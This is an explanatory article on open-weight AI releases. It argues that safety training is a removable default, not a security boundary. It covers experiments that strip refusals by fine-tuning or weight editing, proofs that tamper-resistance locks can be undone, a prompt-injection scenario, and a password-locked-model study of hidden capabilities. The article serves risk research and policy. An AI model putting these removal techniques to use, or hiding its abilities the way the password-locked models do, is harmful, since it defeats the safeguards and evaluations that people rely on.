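# Released AI model weights as a capability transfer rather than an attack surface

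## What is released, and two ways of describing it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have all published such models. By August 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the strongest closed ones by only a few months, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but a holder, anyone with their own copy of the weights, can change them. Some researchers and developers conclude that this training is only a default setting, and that before a release developers should assess what the weights enable a holder to do.

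### Weights, pretraining and safety training

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts these weights whenever the network makes a mistake. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models has 116.8 billion weights, which fill a file of 60.8 gibibytes and fit on one data-centre graphics chip. Training it took 2.1 million hours of chip time, or about 240 years on a single chip, but copying it takes only as long as downloading the file.

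Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of text, across trillions of fragments, and the developer corrects the weights slightly after each error. The network learns grammar, chemistry and programming because they help it predict, without anyone entering facts by hand. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates how much information this process can store in the weights. In small models trained on random data, which contains no pattern to learn, memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a billion weights could store about 450 megabytes. Random data differs from text about a subject like chemistry, but the figure gives a concrete sense in which the file holds information.

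Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or decline them. The developer therefore fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a comparatively small amount of data, and combines this with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Safety training is the part of this second stage that teaches the model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. It changes the same weights by the same kind of adjustment as the earlier training, so someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model is using the kind of operation that taught it to refuse.

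How much does the second stage really change? In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which style of answer to give. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned this into a quantity. For a task T, a target performance δ and a model with weights θ, they define

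C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, given θ, ≥ δ }

that is, the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target when it can use the weights. If a hard task needs only a short program, most of what the task requires was already in the weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so each working program sets an upper limit on it. The authors tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, on models with between 3 and 32 billion weights. For some of these tasks, 151 kilobytes of added material was enough for strong performance.

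The hypothesis is too simple to describe current models, though. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training, the stage in which OpenAI taught gpt-oss to reason and use tools. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a model fresh from pretraining could need megabytes or even gigabytes of added material to reach its best performance, and that post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. So a published model carries abilities from both stages. These experiments did not involve refusals, so they don't show whether safety training in particular is thin, although O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote Jain and colleagues, who earlier described what fine-tuning typically adds as a "wrapper" around unchanged abilities.

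### What a developer controls before and after publication

When a developer serves a model, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. Users send requests over the internet, through a chat page or an interface for other software (an API). Every request passes through a point where the developer can intervene, and publishing the weights removes that point. The table draws on *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025).

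| Control | Served model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them on all traffic | The developer can supply them, and the holder can leave them out |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for patterns of misuse | The developer has no view of private use |
| Identity checks and bans | The developer can turn users away | Only sites that host the files can restrict downloads |
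| Corrections | They reach every user at once | They reach holders who choose to install them |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Existing copies go on working |

Two OpenAI models illustrate the last two rows. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a served model. Outside evaluators found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face when they wrote. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it could not have replaced the copies people already had.

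Taking the files off hosting sites makes copies harder to find, which Bengio and colleagues call a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. A motivated person can still get the model from anyone who saved it or posted it elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes release as "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

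As an intermediate arrangement, some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's own machines. The AI developer Thinking Machines sells such a service, and its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes this as a possible stage on the way to publication, since the provider can still monitor use and revoke access. Customers have sometimes used services of this kind to override safety training, so a model can be altered even if its weights are never published. Publication lets people alter it without anyone else being able to see or stop them.

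Not everyone who has the weights can make much use of them, because the largest models require substantial computing power and expertise to run, let alone retrain. But Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the altered version, and ordinary users then only have to download it.

### Attack surface, security boundary, default setting

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an attack surface as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For a house, these would be the doors and windows. Calling something an attack surface therefore implies that somebody is defending what is inside the boundary.

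A security boundary is a separation that a system is designed to enforce against an adversary. For example, there is a boundary between two people's accounts on a shared computer. Neither person should be able to read the other's files without permission, and if one finds a way, the manufacturer has a flaw to repair. Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* (revised in 2026) lists the boundaries the company undertakes to maintain, as well as things that people commonly mistake for boundaries. The second list includes the separation between a computer's administrator and the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft does not promise to keep administrators out of the kernel because they control the device and can disable its protections.

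A default setting is behaviour that a product ships with and its owner can change, such as pop-up blocking in a web browser. Defaults can matter a lot, because many people never change them. But a user who turns off the pop-up blocker has not broken into the browser.

### A system under attack, or an ability handed over

Many researchers describe an open-weight release in terms of defence. Casper and colleagues write that "the attack surface for open-weight models is larger" than for closed models, and that researchers have done less work on the tools for defending them. On this view, the model is a system with safeguards and the malicious holder is an attacker whom the release has given more ways in, so the natural remedy is a stronger safeguard.

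The other description treats release as a capability transfer, in which the developer gives each holder of the weights the lasting ability to do what the model can do. On this view, the holder is like the administrator in Microsoft's document. The holder owns the machine, chooses the software and decides whether any filter runs, so the developer has no security boundary left to defend. Retraining the model to drop its refusals is then closer to changing a setting than to a break-in, and the developer's question becomes which capabilities it is about to hand over.

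Each description fits some cases. A shop that uses a downloaded model for customer service has a system to defend against misuse by customers, and the model's safety training helps it do so. Releasing weights can also expose other systems to attack. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) describes an automated attack that researchers developed on two open models and that also worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude, which run on their developers' servers. The descriptions differ when the person holding the weights wants the harmful output. In that case, the language of attack surfaces suggests that the developer might still be able to stop that person after release.

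### Three claims that could be false

The capability-transfer view consists of three claims, about safety training, risk and what developers should do, and any one of them could be wrong even if the other two are right.

The capability-transfer description claims that safety training does not bind a determined holder. "Determined" can reasonably be read as having a copy of the weights, competent technical skills and a budget far below the cost of training a comparable model from scratch. If it just meant whoever succeeds, nothing could refute the claim. A safeguard would count against the claim if outside teams on such a budget could not remove it by any form of tampering (changing a model's weights or internal activations so that a safeguard stops working), while the model stayed useful for ordinary work. Survival in tests by the safeguard's own designers would count for much less. Casper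 and colleagues already accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and they aim to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". The dispute is therefore largely about how much compute, data and skill a holder needs to bring back a suppressed or missing ability.

On the capability-transfer view, the risk of releasing weights depends on what they enable, not on how the model behaves as shipped. Tse and colleagues adopt this standard when they ask developers to assess "the upper envelope of what the weights make possible", including what a well-resourced holder could extract by fine-tuning. The claim would be weaker if most people who misuse models used them unmodified, because two models with equal underlying abilities but different defaults would then lead to different amounts of harm. It would also be weaker if the contents of the weights mattered little compared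 with other factors. A model that lacks some dangerous knowledge can still work from a document that the user supplies, and Tse and colleagues themselves let the acceptable level of capability vary with who can access the model, the conditions of use and how well a society can absorb harm.

"Enable" is also a comparative word. If holders can already do the same things with existing models and tools, a release adds little, however alarming the model looks in isolation. The risk a release does add is usually called marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues warn, however, that small increases can accumulate over successive releases.

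The remaining claim is that developers should put their effort into the contents of the weights and the decision to release them. This recommendation does not follow from the other two claims, and it assumes that developers can shape those contents and measure them well enough to decide. Thinking Machines, which is researching ways to leave dangerous knowledge out, grants that a capable model might work out what the developer withheld, and that dangerous knowledge may be too hard to separate from ordinary technical knowledge. Experiments that confirmed either concern would weaken the recommendation. So would evidence that effort spent elsewhere prevents more harm, whether on removable filters that stop accidents and unskilled misuse, on checks by hosting sites or on better defences in society at large. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute judged that curating training data and auditing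 models with full access to the weights are two of the most important techniques, but they offered this as a best guess. Open weights also allow independent research, private use on one's own machines and competition with a few large companies, and a developer that holds a model back gives up some of these benefits. If that loss outweighed the harm prevented, the recommendation would be bad even if both factual claims were true.

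Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims. Theoretical arguments, experiments that remove safety training, and attempts to build tamper-resistant safeguards help test whether safety training constrains someone who holds the weights. Experiments on unlearning (training a finished model to stop showing chosen knowledge) and on filtering pretraining data test whether developers can control what the weights contain. Developers' tests before release estimate how much a model would add to existing risk, and observation of released models shows what holders do with them.

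## The argument that safety training is a default and not a boundary

*Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* (Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, December 2023) is one of the earliest clear statements of the argument. It separates two jobs that people expect safety training to do. The first is to keep ordinary users from running into offensive or dangerous output by accident. The paper argues that safety training does this well, and that OpenAI could not have sold ChatGPT to the general public without it. The second is to stop people who want harmful output. The paper calls safety training "pointless" against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget. A scammer or a terrorist group could pay someone to fine-tune it out of an open model, and a government could train its own model.

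Their argument concerns people who are able and willing to change the weights. They did not conclude that developers should give up safety training. Most people use finished products and lack the time and expertise to install a model and alter it, so even fragile training gets in the way of a teenager who wants help harassing a classmate.

### Four premises

For an open-weight model, the argument needs four premises:

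- The holder has all of the model's weights and chooses the program that runs them.
- Whatever stops the model from giving a harmful answer lies either in that program or in the weights.
- The holder can leave a safeguard out of the program, or train it out of the weights, for much less than the harmful ability is worth to them.
- A protection is a security boundary only if somebody can enforce it against the person it restrains.

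If all four are true, nobody can enforce safety training against the holder, and it is a default setting that lasts until the holder changes it.

The premises about the program and the weights follow almost directly from what an open-weight model is. The premise about cost is a factual claim, and even if it is true of every current safeguard, a future one could make it false. People usually support it by saying that safety training leaves a model's knowledge in place. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, a forum post for policy readers, calls refusal training "behavioral, not epistemic". Only experiments can show how little it costs a holder to access that knowledge.

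The premise about boundaries comes from computer security, and Microsoft's criteria for Windows show how it is applied. When someone reports a way around a protection, Microsoft asks whether the bypass defeats the purpose of a security boundary or a security feature, and whether it is serious enough to need a fix. By default, the company does not issue security updates for bypasses of what it calls defence-in-depth features, which make an attack harder without robustly preventing it. One of these is User Account Control, which asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes. Microsoft also does not commit to issuing updates for bypasses of features that work only as long as an administrator cannot reach the kernel.

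Safety training in a published model is similarly weak because it works only as long as the holder doesn't change the weights, which nobody can guarantee. By Microsoft's reasoning, it would be a defence-in-depth feature at best. That is a slightly more favourable description than "default setting", since such features still stop some attacks.

Having the machine does not defeat every protection, however. BitLocker, which Microsoft treats as a full security feature, encrypts a computer's disk so that someone who steals the machine while it is switched off cannot read the files without the key. Microsoft also commits to keeping ordinary programs outside a Windows enclave, a protected area of memory, from reading what is in it. So the argument applies only when the holder also has everything needed to use the protected thing, as someone who downloads a working open-weight model does.

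### The comparison with copy protection

Film and music companies faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, Doctorow (2004) argued that digital rights management (DRM), the software locks on films and songs, could not work. Cryptography normally involves a sender, a recipient and an attacker who must not learn the message. When a studio sells an encrypted DVD, the recipient and the attacker are the same person. The buyer's player has to decrypt the film or nobody would buy the disc, so the studio gives the attacker the encrypted film, the method of decryption and the key. He said people broke such systems in minutes or days, rarely months.

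He also answered the objection that a lock, like a speed bump, need only stop average users. Those users don't have to break the lock, because they can search online for a copy that a more skilled person has already unlocked. He credited this point to *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a paper by Microsoft's own staff (Biddle, England and colleagues) on the networks people use to share digital content, from file-sharing services to passwords sent by email. People can share a published model in the same way.

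Copy protection is a good guide to what happens when a developer locks an ability away inside the weights, but a poor one when the developer leaves the ability out. A studio cannot sell a film without giving the buyer the film, but a developer may be able to publish a useful model that lacks a particular dangerous ability, because most holders never wanted it.

### Misuse that no refusal could catch

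Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a later essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that much misuse would continue even if a developer made refusals permanent, because the model lacks the context to identify it. A phishing email might tell someone that a project deadline is near and ask them to click a link. Only the web page behind the link is malicious, and the model does not have access to it, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write any emails. They make the same point about biological weapons, since most of the questions a would-be attacker needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

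If harmful and harmless requests draw on the same ability, the case against relying on refusals is stronger, but so is the objection to removing dangerous abilities from the weights, because developers would lose the harmless uses too. This problem is probably worse for some subjects than others. Developers cannot separate the ability to write persuasive emails for criminals from the ability to write them for charities, but detailed knowledge of how to make one pathogen more dangerous may be easier to isolate.

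### Four conclusions about what to do

People who agree that a holder can undo safety training draw very different conclusions from it.

Some papers want developers to withhold the most capable models. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) recommends limits on open-sourcing the most powerful systems so that malicious people cannot remove their safeguards. It also recommends that governments block such people's access to large computing clusters. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would keep open weights for less capable systems because open weights allow private use, independent auditing and adaptation to neglected languages. It would rule them out for frontier systems (its Tier 3) because an outsider could retrain such a model, connect it to other software and pass it on without the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

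A more conditional version comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. If the argument about holders is right, the model's refusals cannot be part of that evidence. The developer would have to show that the altered model could do little harm, or that defences elsewhere would contain it.

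Others, most clearly Narayanan and Kapoor, accept release and want the effort to go into those outside defences. They favour email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses against phishing, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They argue partly that criminals already have models good enough for scams and disinformation, so holding back new ones would come too late. They concede that such defences place a heavy burden on the rest of society.

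*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also opposes relying on closed access, arguing that this would push the problem into places that are harder to see and govern. It compares weights to encryption software, which anyone can copy, and contrasts them with uranium centrifuges. Since governments can inspect physical equipment, it proposes international oversight of AI computing hardware, modelled on nuclear inspection. Such oversight could constrain whoever trains or runs very large models, but it would do little about models small enough to run on a laptop.

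A third group wants to change what the weights contain. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data, and they call the result useful but "not unbreakable". They also connect it to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. If many kinds of tampering fail to bring out a dangerous behaviour, that is evidence the model lacks the ability altogether. Tampering experiments can therefore help measure what is in the weights, even for people who do not expect any safeguard to hold.

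The remaining conclusion is that researchers should make tampering harder. The UK AI Security Institute agrees. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tamper-resistant fine-tuning as a major frontier, while acknowledging that people can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, estimates that curating the training data improves resistance to tampering about tenfold, which is one reason he supports changing what the weights contain.

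People can hold several of these views at once. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, for example, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call for stronger safeguards, more resilient societies and standards for when to release. The camps mostly disagree about questions that the argument about holders and safety training doesn't settle: whether misusers can get a comparable model elsewhere, which harms outside defences can stop, and how well developers can separate dangerous abilities from ordinary ones.

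The argument that safety training is a default also does not settle how much a society should value open weights. *Responsibility follows control*, by a supporter of open models, says the real disagreement is over when the risks justify a restriction, and whether restrictions would make people safer or mainly concentrate power in the largest laboratories. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026, argues that an AI can truly belong to its user only if the user downloads the weights. The essay also recognises that this removes any chance of gatekeeping. The control that makes the model an honest user's own property also lets a criminal remove the safeguards, so a developer cannot easily deny it to criminals alone.

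### Who the adversary is

So far the holder has been the person who wants the harmful output. Often the holder is honest and somebody else is attacking.

A company might download a model and build an assistant to read its employees' email. An outsider could then send a message with hidden instructions to forward private files to the outsider's address, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. This is the case in which Narayanan and colleagues accept comparing safety training to software security, because a single failure can expose someone's personal data. The company has no reason to weaken the model's safety training, and it can add protections around the model.

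Safety training still should not be the main protection. Narayanan and colleagues call relying on it in this way "extremely dubious". EHO Musings' *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026), an essay in a security newsletter, argues that the security boundary for any model, open or closed, lies where the model meets the system around it, and not in the model itself. That system determines which tools the model can use, which files it can open and whose authority it acts with. A company could, for example, deny its assistant permission to send files outside the firm. The essay quotes OpenAI as finding that a model's tendency to break into computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran inside the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT. Whoever holds a model's weights decides whether to build similar safeguards, so a hostile holder can leave them out.

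Published weights make the outsider's job easier, because the outsider can download the model that the company uses, try thousands of messages on a private copy and send only one that works. The company sees a single email, and no provider sees the testing. Testing on open models can also help against closed ones, as shown by the automated attack that carried over to GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Bengio and colleagues add that such flaws are harder to find by running closed models alone, because their providers monitor and control use. In this sense a release does enlarge an attack surface, which belongs to the systems that honest people have built, including some built on other models.

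Özcan and colleagues point out that users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often fail to detect the change. A safeguard that survived ordinary fine-tuning would help these users even if a determined attacker could remove it.

A single release can both transfer a capability and add to an attack surface. If a thousand companies and one criminal gang download the same file, the companies have a new system to defend, while the gang can do something it couldn't do before. Better safety training would help the companies but only briefly delay the gang. Evidence that a model resists manipulation by outsiders therefore applies to the companies, and a developer cannot use it to show that the gang will fail.

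### Measuring a lock by what it costs to break

Supporters of tamper resistance can object that the argument sets an unfair standard. In principle, someone could break most ciphers by trying every possible key, but the ciphers are still useful because this would take far too much computing. Cryptographers therefore define security against attackers with limited computing. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies this practice to published weights, defining a scheme as secure if every adversary within the stated computational limits has at most a negligible chance of success. By that standard, a lock inside the weights would be a security boundary if undoing it took more computing than any likely attacker could use.

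The objection is correct. Safety training is a default setting because it is cheap to undo, and the argument cannot claim that holding the weights will make every future safeguard cheap to undo as well. But a lock on a published model has to meet a higher standard than a cipher. Someone who finds the key to a cipher can normally read only the messages encrypted with that key, whereas someone who unlocks a model can give the unlocked version to everyone. If the work cost $20,000 and a thousand people downloaded the result, the cost would be $20 per person. Nobody can recall the published copies, so the lock also has to withstand methods that attackers invent years later and run on cheaper computers.

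There is also a ceiling on what any such lock can achieve, because a holder who wants an ability does not have to get it from the locked model. Let R be the recovery cost, which is the cost of undoing the lock and bringing the ability back. Let T be the cost of training a comparable model from scratch, and A the cost of adapting another available model to do the same thing. A holder who chooses the cheapest route pays

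min(R, T, A)

and raising R above the smaller of T and A has no further effect. The figures below are invented to show how this works. They assume that training a comparable model would cost $50 million.

| Situation | Undoing the lock (R) | Adapting another model (A) | What the holder pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | $500 | $200,000 | $500 |
| Moderate lock | $20,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
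| Very strong lock | $5 million | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Very strong lock, after a rival publishes a comparable model without one | $5 million | $600 | $600 |

The moderate safeguard makes misuse forty times as expensive. The very strong safeguard costs 250 times as much to remove as the moderate one, but someone who holds the weights pays only ten times as much to misuse a model, because adapting a different model is cheaper than removing the safeguard. Once the rival's model appears, the very strong safeguard achieves almost nothing.

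A lock is worth most on a model that is well ahead of every available alternative, and its value can disappear the day another developer publishes a comparable model. If other developers lock their models too, A rises and the lock is worth more. Withholding a model has the same ceiling, because it makes R infinite. The value of both policies depends on the marginal risk of the release.

The formula simplifies by expressing everything in money. Skill, time and the need for secrecy also matter, and some people who could run a ready-made model could not retrain one at any price. "Comparable" means comparable at the task the holder cares about, so the ceiling is very low for writing scam emails, which many models can do, and higher for an ability few models have.

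Distillation, the practice of training a new model to imitate an existing one's outputs, limits R itself. Yang and colleagues observe that an adversary with enough computing power could distil a protected model into a more efficient one. The new model would not inherit a lock that depended on the structure of the old weights, although the adversary might still have to teach it whatever the original refused to produce.

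### What the theory of locks adds

Some researchers have tried to lock models by making further training extremely slow. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents one such lock and proves that an informed attacker can undo it, along with a broad class of similar locks.

Fine-tuning changes the weights in steps, each of which should reduce the model's error on the new data. If the error changes gently as the weights move, the steps can be long. If it curves sharply, a long step overshoots and makes the model worse, so training has to proceed in tiny steps. For a smooth, bowl-shaped error surface and the best method of its type, the error is certain to come within ε of the minimum once the number of steps k satisfies

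k ≥ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

Here L is a limit on how sharply the surface curves, and ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. A larger distance would also slow training, but a pretrained model usually starts close to θ*, and earlier attempts to increase the distance did not work well. Rosati and colleagues therefore concentrate on L. Multiplying L by 10,000 multiplies the number of steps in this formula by about 100.

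Their method, spectral deformation or SpecDef, increases the curvature without changing the model's answers. To see how this is possible, suppose a very simple network outputs a × b × x, where x is the input and a and b are weights. The output is x when a and b are both 1, and also when a = 1,000 and b = 0.001. Adding 0.001 to b changes the output by 0.1% in the first case but doubles it in the second, so anyone training the second version has to adjust b in very small steps. SpecDef similarly multiplies the strongest effects of selected layers in a real model by a large factor, then adds layers that cancel the multiplication.

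SpecDef worked well against ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers took an 8-billion-weight Llama model in which another method had suppressed biological knowledge, and tried to restore that knowledge. They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a test that uses harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Without SpecDef, the model soon passed 60 per cent. With SpecDef at a multiplier of 10,000, training broke down at every speed they tried and the score stayed near 20 per cent. General ability hardly changed, even at much larger multipliers. But SpecDef blocks all further training, harmless as well as harmful, so honest users could no longer adapt the model to their own language or trade, which is one of the main reasons for publishing weights.

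The negative result concerns an attacker who knows what has happened. Rosati and colleagues assume that the inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices do not greatly amplify signals. Under these conditions, they prove, the weight matrices are the only place where a developer can raise the curvature without limit. They then prove that an attacker can reverse the effect by enlarging the network. If M is the largest factor by which any layer stretches its input, a network about k times as large can have a largest factor of only

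M^(1/k)

and still give the same answers. A factor of one million falls to 1,000 in a network twice as large, to 100 in one three times as large and to about 32 in one four times as large. The defender gains little by choosing a bigger number, since squaring M only doubles the size that the attacker needs.

They checked this on a small model with 360 million weights, locking every layer, which by itself more than doubled the model's size. Undoing the lock required enlarging the model again, by about four times with a multiplier of 100,000 and about ten times with a multiplier of ten million. With the larger multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time for each training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The lock did increase the resources needed for recovery, but only by a modest multiple of an already small amount.

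Rosati and colleagues conclude that such locks are useful for safety, which they define as cases without an adversary, but cannot guarantee security against a motivated adversary. The proof covers methods that work by slowing training, so it does not show that every lock must fail. It also leaves out attackers who have the resources to distil the model or train their own, and attacks that manipulate a model without retraining it. Including any of these attackers or attacks would only make the defender's position worse.

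Other schemes hide the original weights. TaylorMLP publishes a transformed version of a model, which gives the same answers but runs up to eight times more slowly. It was meant to protect the owner's property and discourage large-scale abuse. Yang and colleagues extracted the original weights from the transformed ones. Even a scheme that prevented this would leave much of the misuse problem unsolved, because anyone who can run the transformed model can use its capabilities.

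*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) studies a more ambitious idea, models that anyone could download but that would give good answers only when each request came with a token from the owner. A simple check would fail because the holder could find it in the code and delete it. The paper's goal is a check so entangled with the rest of the model that removing it would take as much work as retraining from scratch. Making it any harder to remove would add little protection, since the holder could retrain instead.

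They prove that no scheme of this kind can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, since the attacker could eventually learn to imitate the model from the answers alone. Under simplified assumptions, the number of answers needed grows with the model's complexity and with 1/ε², where ε is the imitator's tolerated error, so an owner would have to ration permissions. They also show that a secure scheme exists if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible for the type of model in question. Such obfuscation scrambles programs so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from.

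The practical substitutes that Cheng and colleagues compare have serious drawbacks. Ordinary code scrambling is fast but has no proof of security. Sealed hardware works only as well as its manufacturer made it. Calculating on encrypted data offers proofs but multiplies the work by between 1,000 and 100,000, so an answer that now takes one second would take from 17 minutes to more than a day. The team also built a system that needs less computation, which plants secret test questions in the model and uses them to catch services that run it without permission. A service that skipped the permission step for a tenth of its traffic would escape 50 independent checks only about once in 200 times. But the checks reach only services that answer the public, not people who run the model privately.

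The schemes with the strongest protection all withhold something from the holder, whether a decryption key, a permission token or access to the inside of a chip. BitLocker stops a laptop thief in the same way. Such a scheme would give the developer a real boundary to defend, but people could no longer run and modify the model as they liked, so it would not be an open-weight model in the usual sense.

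## Experiments on how much capability remains under safety training

In 2023 researchers began to report that a little further training could undo a model's refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) examined Meta's downloadable Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune on OpenAI's machines. As few as ten examples were enough for GPT-3.5. In the same year Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, and in 2024 Arditi and colleagues showed that editing the weights directly could remove refusals without any training. The models' general ability stayed largely intact, which suggested that safety training had reduced their willingness to help with harmful requests but not their ability to do so. Later experiments tried to measure willingness and ability separately.

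### The Safety Gap Toolkit

The safety research organisation FAR.AI built a set of software tools for this purpose. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capacity between the model as shipped and the same model without its safeguards. Ideally, a tester would ask for real help with weapons and have experts mark the answers. The team knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so they multiply two simpler measures:

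effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, the set of harmless multiple-choice questions that includes WMDP-Bio. Refusals could hide a model's knowledge, so the toolkit checks which of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability, regardless of what it would have written. Compliance is the share of 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks that the model answers instead of refusing, as judged by an automated grader.

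The experiments covered Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The table gives the biology results for Llama before and after fine-tuning on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers.

| Llama 3 model | Accuracy | Compliance | Accuracy × compliance | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
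| 3 billion | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

Compliance rose greatly while accuracy hardly changed, which means the shipped models already had the knowledge this test measures. The experiment did not test the models before safety training, so that training may have removed some knowledge, but a model that still scores 85 per cent has not lost much.

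The gap between a model's scores before and after its safeguards are removed roughly doubles from the smallest Llama model to the largest, though not smoothly. The 70-billion-parameter model complied with 18 per cent of the biology requests as shipped (the earlier version 3.1 complied with 39 per cent), so removing its safeguards added less. The smallest Qwen model complied with 74 per cent as shipped, and fine-tuning on the harmful examples lowered its score. A small gap can mean that a model has little capability or that it never refused much. For a developer deciding whether to publish the weights, the score after removal is more useful than the gap.

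That score also rises with model size, from 0.33 to 0.68 in the Llama family, partly because larger models know more and partly because they complied more often after the same treatment. If the largest model had complied only as often as the smallest, it would have scored 0.49.

General ability does not always survive intact. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples cut the 8-billion-parameter model's score on ordinary trivia questions from 93 to 70 per cent, although the largest model lost only five points. Editing the weights directly did much less damage. The edited 8-billion-parameter model complied with 98 per cent of the biology requests and still scored 92 per cent on trivia.

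### What prompts alone can miss

Developers usually look for dangerous abilities by searching for prompts that bring them out. These tests give only a lower bound on the capabilities in a model's weights, because nobody can try every prompt and an untried one might reveal an ability the tests missed. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that the possible strings of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) far outnumber the particles in the known universe.

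To find out how low that bound might be, they compared five prompt attacks with six kinds of tampering on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B whose biological knowledge researchers had tried to suppress. In 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of that knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried prompt attacks that it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well as those attacks in 60 of the 65 versions.

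Tampering attacks sometimes recovered far more capability than prompt attacks. One version scored 26 per cent on the biology test, about what guessing would achieve. The best prompt attack raised this only to 28 per cent, so someone who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66 per cent, close to the original model's 70.

Those 65 models had undergone unlearning, which differs from ordinary safety training, so the team repeated the comparison on eight models trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. All eight refusal-trained models were vulnerable to tampering, and fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts. Every model in the study descended from the same 8-billion-weight original, so other models may behave differently.

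Some of the fine-tuning in the unlearning experiments used material about biology, so when the score rises afterward, it is unclear whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned something new.

### Models with a password

Experimenters can get around this problem by deliberately hiding an ability, so that they know it is there. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion weights learned to program as badly as one with 1 billion unless it received the password. The researchers then tried to restore its performance through further training without the password.

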